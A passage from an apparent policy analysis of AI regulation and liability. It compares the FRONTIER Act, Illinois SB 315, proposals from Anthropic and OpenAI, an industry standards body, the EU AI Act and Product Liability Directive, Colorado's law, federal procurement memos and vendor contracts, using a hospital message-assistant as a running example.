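The bill counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a first version and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bill covers the improved model. Some of Anthropic's models could therefore be over the threshold if Kaplan's figures leave out the training of earlier versions that those models share.

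But the definition doesn't clearly include the computing used to train a separate model whose answers the new model learns from. A developer might use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 4 × 10²⁵ to train a small one from scratch on the large model's answers. The large model would be covered, but the small one apparently wouldn't, even if it had learned most of the same skills. The bill's drafters knew about this technique, because emergency orders extend to later models trained largely on the outputs of a suspended one, but they didn't put a similar rule in the threshold.

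The company in this example would still count as a frontier developer because of its large model, and if it were big enough, it would need a safety framework and assessments. But the framework, public reports and emergency powers need only cover models above the threshold. A vendor that built the hospital's assistant on the small model might have no report to read.

The under secretary has to review the bill's computing threshold at least every two years and consider improvements in efficiency, but may only raise it. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. The bill would no longer cover it, and officials couldn't lower the threshold to correct this. A threshold that can only rise protects small companies from officials who want more power, but it works poorly when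 the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling.

States might be unable to fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. This ban would apply to AI models of any size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. States could still regulate hospitals and other users of AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

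Anthropic's June framework sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. It also suggests that governments may later need a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would cover the small model in the example, but someone would first have to test the model to learn whether the rules applied.

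### Illinois

Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring outside audits of the most advanced AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

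The Illinois audits are compliance audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will compare each company with its own published standards. That gives companies some reason to promise less. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the first Illinois audit might never take place, but the federal bill would require a similar one.

### Two developers' proposals

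Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for federal rules within about a week of each other in June. They agree that outsiders should examine the most capable models but disagree about what should happen next.

Under Anthropic's plan, developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the full report, test the models, question the company and publish a review. A government agency could act if:

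- the developer hadn't produced the required documents
- the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough
- the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe

The rule about time and access would make an unfinished test count against the developer. But the developer might still benefit from a thorough test that left real doubt, because the agency could act on the last ground only if someone had found a significant risk. As one safeguard against overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency shouldn't be able to rely on its own assessment of the risk.

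The penalties could include fines, a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Anthropic leaves open whether the agency could impose these itself or would have to sue. Under the draft bill Anthropic gave lawmakers in October, the agency would have to sue.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't approve or block anything. The developer would make the decision, publish the findings and explain its response. Large developers would also hire an auditor every year to check their compliance, and organisations certified by CAISI would carry out regular technical assessments.

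If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. American drug law had a similar default before 1962, but the drug regulator, unlike CAISI, could refuse a drug. If the government underfunded CAISI, late evaluations would become more common.

OpenAI proposes the opposite rule for the government's own computers. It says federal agencies shouldn't use advanced AI systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, or buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. If CAISI ran out of time to evaluate a new model, a private hospital could buy an assistant built on it, while a federal veterans' hospital might have to wait. There is no obvious reason why patients at the veterans' hospital need more protection than those at the private one.

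### The industry's own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set standards themselves, through a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

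The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. Most brokers must join it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Nobody has said how the AI authority would enforce its standards.

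李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's report, that the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't agreed on whether it should also test models itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI. If it certified auditors, the companies being audited would have created the body that decides who is qualified to audit them.

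The schemes differ most in the last two columns of this table:

| Scheme | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | What follows from failure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large developers | An auditor the developer hires | Fines for not following its own framework | Bill; lapses in January unless passed |
| FRONTIER Act, six-monthly assessment | Very large developers | A licensed assessor the developer hires | A written response; suspension only if catastrophe is imminent | The same bill |
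| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | An outside auditor, using the developer's own framework | Fines | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers and their evaluators | An evaluator, then a government agency | Fines, blocked releases or limits on use | Proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with the developer's tests | The developer, after CAISI's advice | Publicity; no federal use of unevaluated models | Proposal |
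| Standards Authority | Probably the member companies | Certified auditors, perhaps the authority itself | Not decided | Planned for launch by early 2027 |

### Capture by the industry

Critics of all these schemes worry that developers will end up controlling the people who check them, and New York State offers some evidence for this. Its legislature first included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but the NYU Stern Center says the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite heavy lobbying.

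Fathom considers OpenAI's plan the weakest federal proposal on independence, because developers would hire their own auditors and CAISI would set only the audit method. If the standard covers how to measure risk but not how much risk is acceptable, the developer makes the most important decision. Fathom's criticism is fair, although the FRONTIER Act also lets developers hire their assessors, and the competition between assessors that Fathom prefers tempts them to be lenient.

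The industry's authority faces the strongest form of this criticism. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. 李 quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body. The planners had considered METR's chief executive as a scientific adviser, though they hadn't contacted everyone on their list. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so the appointment would bring one of the few experienced outside reviewers closer to the companies it examines.

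Moving the decision to government reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Officials who license assessors may hope to work for a developer later, and a government that wants its country to win a technological race may prefer lenient assessors. Random assignment and compulsory pooled funding help in both cases because they leave fewer decisions to influence. Only Anthropic's framework suggests both measures, as options.

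### Delay and protection for large firms

Other critics fear that testing will hold up useful products. OpenAI responds to this concern by proposing a deadline for CAISI and exempting small updates from a new evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a detailed commentary on OpenAI's document, argues that most of what the plan needs doesn't exist yet and that policymakers would have to build much of it. Until they do, models would either wait in long queues or get through untested, depending on how strict the rule is.

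A levy on developers could pay for enough testers to avoid this choice. The FRONTIER Act has a similar charge for large developers, but it covers only the cost of keeping a register of them. The Act also delays the adequacy assessments until a year after the government first licenses an assessor with room for a new client. Developers therefore don't have to get an assessment before anyone can provide one, but if no organisation gets a licence, the assessments never start.

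Some people in the industry worry that the new authority will favour the companies that founded it. According to 李, the first round of evaluations probably won't cover Meta or most developers of open models, but they could have to meet the standards later if their models become capable enough. They would then have to follow rules their competitors wrote. For example, a requirement to monitor every user continuously would suit companies that sell access online, but no developer of a downloadable model could comply.

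The bills and laws partly address the cost of audits by exempting small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company with that much money can afford an audit. The exemption works less well when a company publishes a capable model on a small budget, because the company might stay outside the rules until its model is already widely used.

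Licensing can also protect established testers from competition. A new organisation with a better method would need officials to accept its plan before it could assess a very large developer. The FRONTIER Act would let it work as a subcontractor in the meantime, and require the government's auditors to report every year on whether new assessors could enter the market.

The federal proposals deal with catastrophes, so none of them would require anyone to test the hospital's message assistant for missed emergencies. Fathom prefers a voluntary scheme for ordinary harms, and describes a pilot that Connecticut authorised in May. The state sets safety goals, independent experts check whether a product meets them, and companies that pass can say so in their advertising. A vendor might join if hospitals asked for the certificate, but the vendors with the worst products would have the least reason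 to apply.

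## How laws, purchasing rules and contracts divide the burden

For a product like the hospital's message assistant, other rules divide the work of proving it safe between the seller and the buyer. Some apply before the sale, some while the hospital uses the assistant, and some only after a patient is harmed.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. The message assistant could qualify because the Act's list includes systems that triage emergency patients, or because software that flags urgent symptoms may be a medical device. A tool sold only to polish the wording of replies might fall into neither category, so the classification depends heavily on the purpose the seller states.

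The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the system's provider. The application vendor is therefore the provider of the assistant, and the developer is the provider of the model inside it.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as it has stood since July. Before selling a high-risk assistant, the vendor must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them until it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It must also test the assistant against measures and thresholds set in advance, and write documentation that demonstrates compliance. In its instructions to the hospital, the vendor must state the accuracy it found, any known circumstances that could change that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the assistant performs for particular groups of people. This information comes close to the specimen page and goes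 well beyond what Article 53 requires the developer to tell the vendor.

If a national authority asks, the vendor must show that the assistant complies. The vendor therefore carries the burden of producing evidence and, on paper, the burden of persuasion. But the Act sets no maximum number of missed emergencies, and for most of the listed uses nobody outside the company checks its reasoning before the sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess listed systems themselves, except for some biometric systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how the provider checks its own quality management, documentation and design process.

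A vendor that convinced itself that nine missed emergencies per thousand was acceptable could therefore sell the assistant until an authority objected. If the assistant were a medical device, it would have to follow the procedure in the device rules, which often require an outside assessor. The Commission can also require outside assessment for more of the listed uses if self-assessment works badly.

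The hospital's duties mostly concern its own conduct. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the assistant and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the assistant endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. Before starting any of the listed uses, public hospitals and private ones that provide public services must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

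None of this requires the hospital to measure the assistant's error rate on its own messages before switching it on. In the earlier example, the developer accurately reported a 1.45% error rate from its test, but the model made errors on 5.5% of the hospital's messages. If the vendor knew that the model was less accurate on hard messages, the Act would require it to disclose this. The hospital would still need to notice that half of its messages are hard.

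#### When the buyer becomes the provider

A buyer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital bought a tool that only polishes replies and then instructed it to also flag emergencies, the hospital would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to do all the testing and paperwork that the vendor had not done.

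The first provider then no longer counts as the system's provider, but it must help the new one. The July amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to provide technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the hospital with the whole burden and none of the vendor's evidence.

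Vendors are better protected against developers. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access to give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models must meet it even if they publish the weights.

These duties have yet to start. National Law Review reports that the July amendment moved the date for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the delays as 16 and 12 months and says that duties already in force remain so. An EU hospital that buys an AI assistant this winter can ask for the instructions for use that the Act will require, but vendors don't have to supply them yet.

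### Colorado's fight over who pays

In the United States, developers and deployers have fought most openly in Colorado. In May 2024 the state passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI tool unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex or another protected trait. The law gave both developers and deployers a duty of care, and required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess their tools' effects. The governor signed it with misgivings and asked for changes before it took effect.

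During 2025, technology companies wanted fewer duties and didn't want to be responsible for how customers used their products. Deployers such as hospitals, schools and banks objected to being responsible for faults in software they had bought and couldn't inspect. Consumer and labour groups wanted people to be told when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to be able to challenge that decision.

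At a special session in August 2025, Senator Robert Rodriguez proposed a shorter law that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. Negotiators nearly reached a compromise, but the talks failed, mainly because technology companies would not accept that liability. Legislators could agree only to postpone the 2024 law to June 30, 2026.

It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and LawFuel reports that the US Justice Department joined xAI's side on April 24, 2026, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement three days later. The legislature then passed a replacement, 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on May 14.

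#### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the bill drops the duty of care for both developers and deployers. The bill leaves mainly a duty to inform.

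Under this law, a developer must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and what its known risks and limits are. The developer must also give notice of important updates "within a reasonable time", which is vaguer than the 60 days in the specimen page and might allow notice after the update. It doesn't have to run any tests or hand over test results.

A deployer must tell people when it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. A rejected loan applicant can therefore get an explanation without proving anything, but must still prove discrimination to get compensation.

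The new law also settles the liability dispute that caused the talks to fail. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes a change from joint and several liability to comparative fault. Suppose a court awards a loan applicant $100,000 and finds the bank 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect all of it from the bank, which would then have to seek $40,000 from the developer. Under comparative fault, the applicant collects $60,000 from the bank and gets nothing more if the developer has gone out of business. The new law doesn't abolish joint liability where Colorado's other laws already allow it.

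A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised or contracted for. This is fair to a developer whose customer misuses the tool, but it also gives developers a reason to list few intended uses, so that they can later argue that the deployer's use was not on the list. Deployers have a reason to keep records showing that they followed the instructions.

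The law voids any contract clause that makes a developer or buyer pay for the other's own discrimination. A developer that supplied the required documents can still protect itself by contract against uses it never intended. Both companies can also insure themselves.

#### Who enforces it, and against whom

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform, and until 2030 the office must generally give companies 60 days to correct a violation before it acts. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

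Colorado's duties to inform mostly don't cover the hospital's assistant. Hospitals that are subject to the federal health privacy law are exempt, as are the companies that handle patient data for them, except in employment decisions. The hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with more detail if AI decides who gets financial help.

The dispute is now over the attorney general's rules. In October, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. The Chamber also wants to narrow the draft's presumption about when a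 tool counts as influencing a decision. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. As of November 20, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### What US agencies test before they buy

The US federal government is a large enough buyer to set its own terms, and it has made itself responsible for much of the testing. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it.

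The first, M-25-21, concerns "high-impact" uses, where an agency relies on AI for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the system under conditions like those in which it will be used and assess its likely effects in writing. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to contest a decision. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop any use that didn't meet the requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

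A veterans' hospital that let an AI assistant flag emergencies would probably have to do all this. If the hospital couldn't inspect the model, it would have to test it from the outside, as banks do with models they buy.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, applies to purchases that began in October 2025 or later. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they bought, and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Vendors can't train publicly available AI on an agency's private data without the agency's consent. The testing and notice terms would solve two of the private hospital's problems, the contract's ban on testing and the unannounced update.

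A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, lists what agencies must get from sellers of large language models. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, a model or system card or something similar, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including test results. The memorandum carries out a presidential order about political bias in AI, so it mainly covers whether models are truthful and neutral. A vendor could meet the minimum requirements without disclosing how often its assistant misses an emergency.

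The federal approach therefore puts most of the burden of production on the buyer and gives the buyer the contractual rights it needs to meet that burden. OpenAI's proposal to keep unevaluated models out of federal agencies would add an outside evaluation. Few hospitals could copy the federal approach, because few are big enough to dictate contract terms to a vendor.

### When a product injures someone in the EU

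All these rules try to prevent harm. Liability law determines who can recover money after harm has happened and what they have to prove. For injured people in the EU, the main liability law is the new Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says it applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

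The new directive treats software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that the directive regards developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells an assistant under its own name is also a manufacturer, and so is the maker of a defective component. The model inside an assistant would probably count as a component. All of these companies are liable without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

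By default, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it makes this easier in two ways.

The first is court-ordered disclosure. If a patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A judge could therefore order a vendor to give a patient test results that it never had to show the hospital.

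The second is a set of presumptions. A court has to presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. For complicated products, a patient who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or its effect only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. According to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*, this presumption is likely to matter most for AI, because outsiders often can't tell how such a product works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

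The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption about safety rules. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so a vendor can't break them before then. A patient would have to point to another mandatory rule, such as one for medical devices.

#### What the company can still prove

A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some EU countries may remove this defence. AI developers may rely on it often, because they regularly say that the science of testing is immature. But the defence depends on the general state of knowledge, so a developer that hadn't looked for a fault couldn't plead its own ignorance.

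Manufacturers can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is narrower for software, because a company stays liable for defects caused by updates under its control and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that replaced the model inside the assistant couldn't defend itself by showing that the old version was safe.

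#### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The hospital therefore can't use it to recover the price of a useless assistant, overtime pay for staff who corrected its errors, or income lost when patients went elsewhere.

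The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but a customer can't use the directive to recover money lost when the agent makes a bad payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

### Proving fault

A second EU directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by businesses and claims against organisations that only use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw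 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Claims based on fault now depend on each country's own law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this leaves and argues for a new attempt. Recent incidents with AI agents have also raised the question of who pays when a system harms someone during a test, before anyone has sold it, which hardly came up when the old proposal was written. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to revive the rules. A Green member mocked the idea that liability stifles innovation by pointing out that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

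The American dispute is about whether liability should depend on fault. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable one would have, while strict liability makes the company pay for the harm however careful it was.

Suppose an extra test would cost a developer $50,000 and reduce the chance of a $4 million injury by one percentage point, an expected saving of $40,000. Under negligence, a court might find it reasonable to skip the test, and an injured patient would then get nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would still skip the test, because paying for injuries is cheaper on average, but would have to compensate the patient.

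The two rules differ more when the court can't work out those figures. Under negligence, the patient has to identify the test the developer should have run and show that it would have helped. The developer holds most of that evidence. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh every precaution itself, including ones no patient's lawyer would think of, as well as whether to release the model at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued on such grounds for strict liability when advanced AI causes the kind of harm that makes it unusually dangerous.

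Opponents reply, as Howard did about SB 1047, that only large firms could afford to be held responsible for what others do with their models. They also worry that buyers would take less care if somebody else always paid. The second objection is weaker if buyers remain liable for their own mistakes, as they usually do.

Even under strict liability, a claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective. Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative existed, a test that resembles negligence. Courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app.

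Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the burden in opposite directions. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications. The professional would still be responsible for checking the AI's answers. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or a failure to warn. Deployers could also be held liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system.

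### What vendors promise in contracts

For the hospital's own losses, the contract matters most, especially three kinds of clause. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it will perform as documented. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues.

There is little public data on how common these contract terms are. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts and sells ratings of them, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. It also found that 17% gave a warranty that they complied with regulations. Large buyers treat standard terms as a starting point for negotiation, so these figures probably describe small hospitals' contracts better than large ones'.

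Under their standard terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and did not promise that their models' answers would be accurate. Both did promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that helps a publisher more than a hospital, whose main concern is claims from patients.

A liability cap based on fees shrinks at each step from buyer to developer. Suppose the hospital pays the vendor €300,000 a year for the assistant, and the vendor pays the developer €40,000 a year to serve this hospital. If a fault in the model costs the hospital €2 million, the hospital can recover at most €300,000 from the vendor. The vendor can recover at most €40,000 from the developer, assuming the developer's cap counts only the fees for this hospital. The developer is best placed to prevent the fault but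 has the least to lose under the contract.

#### A promise the hospital can test

A warranty that the assistant is "accurate" is as hard to test as a claim that it is "safe". The hospital could instead ask the vendor to promise no more than five missed emergencies per thousand messages. Even then, the burden of proof would shift to the hospital after the sale.

In the hospital's test of 4,000 messages before the purchase, an assistant passed if it missed no more than 12 emergencies. After the sale, the hospital has to show that the assistant exceeds the limit, and doing so with the same confidence would take at least 29 misses. If the assistant missed 20 emergencies in a repeat test, it would have failed the original test, but the hospital couldn't prove a breach.

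A civil court might accept fewer than 29, since it normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. But the hospital would do better to set the number in the contract, along with who runs the test and what happens if the vendor refuses access. It could also make part of the payment depend on the result, as Sweeney recommends. The vendor would then have to produce evidence to collect that money, and the hospital wouldn't have to sue.

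#### Insurance

Insurance can cover losses above a vendor's liability cap, but insurers are becoming more careful about AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. A hospital should therefore check its own policy as well as the vendor's. If the vendor has promised to pay for patients' claims, it can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow.

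An insurer that offers cover has a reason to demand evidence first, as a bank examiner does. If it charged less to cover an assistant that had passed an outside test, the vendor would gain from testing even if no law required it. Rare harms are hard to price because the insurer has few past claims to learn from.

### One harmful message

Suppose the hospital is in an EU country and bought the assistant after December 9, 2026. A patient writes that the pain in her abdomen has moved to the lower right side and that she now has a fever. The assistant doesn't flag the message and drafts a reply suggesting that she rest and write again in two days. A busy nurse sends it unedited. The patient's appendix bursts, leaving her with a lasting injury.

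#### The patient's claim

She can sue the vendor under the directive. She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps by submitting the reply and a surgeon's opinion that it was dangerous. The court can then order the vendor to disclose the assistant's logs, its test results and the instructions the vendor gave the model. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect.

One missed emergency doesn't prove that the assistant was defective, since even a good one misses some. The vendor might produce a test showing only three misses per thousand. But the legal standard is the safety people are entitled to expect, and the patient never agreed to the hospital's limit. If the assistant's very purpose is to prevent harm, the directive also requires the court to consider the assistant's failure to do so.

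She must then show that the defect caused her injury. Suppose that 20% of patients with her symptoms suffer lasting harm when a doctor sees them the same day, and 50% do after such a delay. If delay never helps anyone, it caused (50 − 20) ÷ 50, or 60%, of the injuries among delayed patients. That would meet a "more likely than not" standard. If 30% of patients seen the same day suffered lasting harm, the share would fall to 40% and she might lose.

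A presumption of causation could spare her this calculation. If she proved the defect, and her injury was typical of a missed emergency, the vendor would have to show that something else caused the injury. It could prove, for example, that her appendix had already burst when she wrote.

The vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the nurse, because the directive doesn't let a third party's mistake lower a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The vendor may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient could also sue the hospital, but she would normally have to prove that the nurse or the hospital was careless.

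She can also sue the developer if its model was defective. The developer might argue that the fault lay in the vendor's instruction to keep replies short, but it would have to prove this. It could get good evidence by running her message many times with and without the instruction, if it still had the version of the model that answered her.

#### The hospital's claim

The hospital has a much harder case against the vendor. Under a typical contract, it would have to show that the vendor broke a specific promise, and a single missed message doesn't break a promise about an error rate. The vendor can also point to its instructions, which told staff to read every draft.

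| Question | Patient against vendor, under the directive | Hospital against vendor, under a typical contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves the fault in the product? | The patient, unless a presumption applies and the vendor can't rebut it | The hospital, by showing a broken promise |
| Who can get the vendor's test results? | The patient, through the court | The hospital, if the contract or national procedure allows it |
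| Who proves what caused the loss? | The patient, often with a presumption | The hospital |
| Does the nurse's mistake matter? | It doesn't reduce what the vendor owes her | The vendor can use it as a defence |
| How much can the claimant recover? | All the losses that the directive covers | No more than the cap |

If the patient wins €2 million from the hospital for the nurse's carelessness, the hospital could recover at most €300,000 from the vendor under the contract. National law might let the hospital or its insurer take over the patient's claim against the vendor after paying her. The directive allows such claims and forbids contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. But the vendor would argue that the hospital agreed to the cap and can't avoid it by using the patient's claim.
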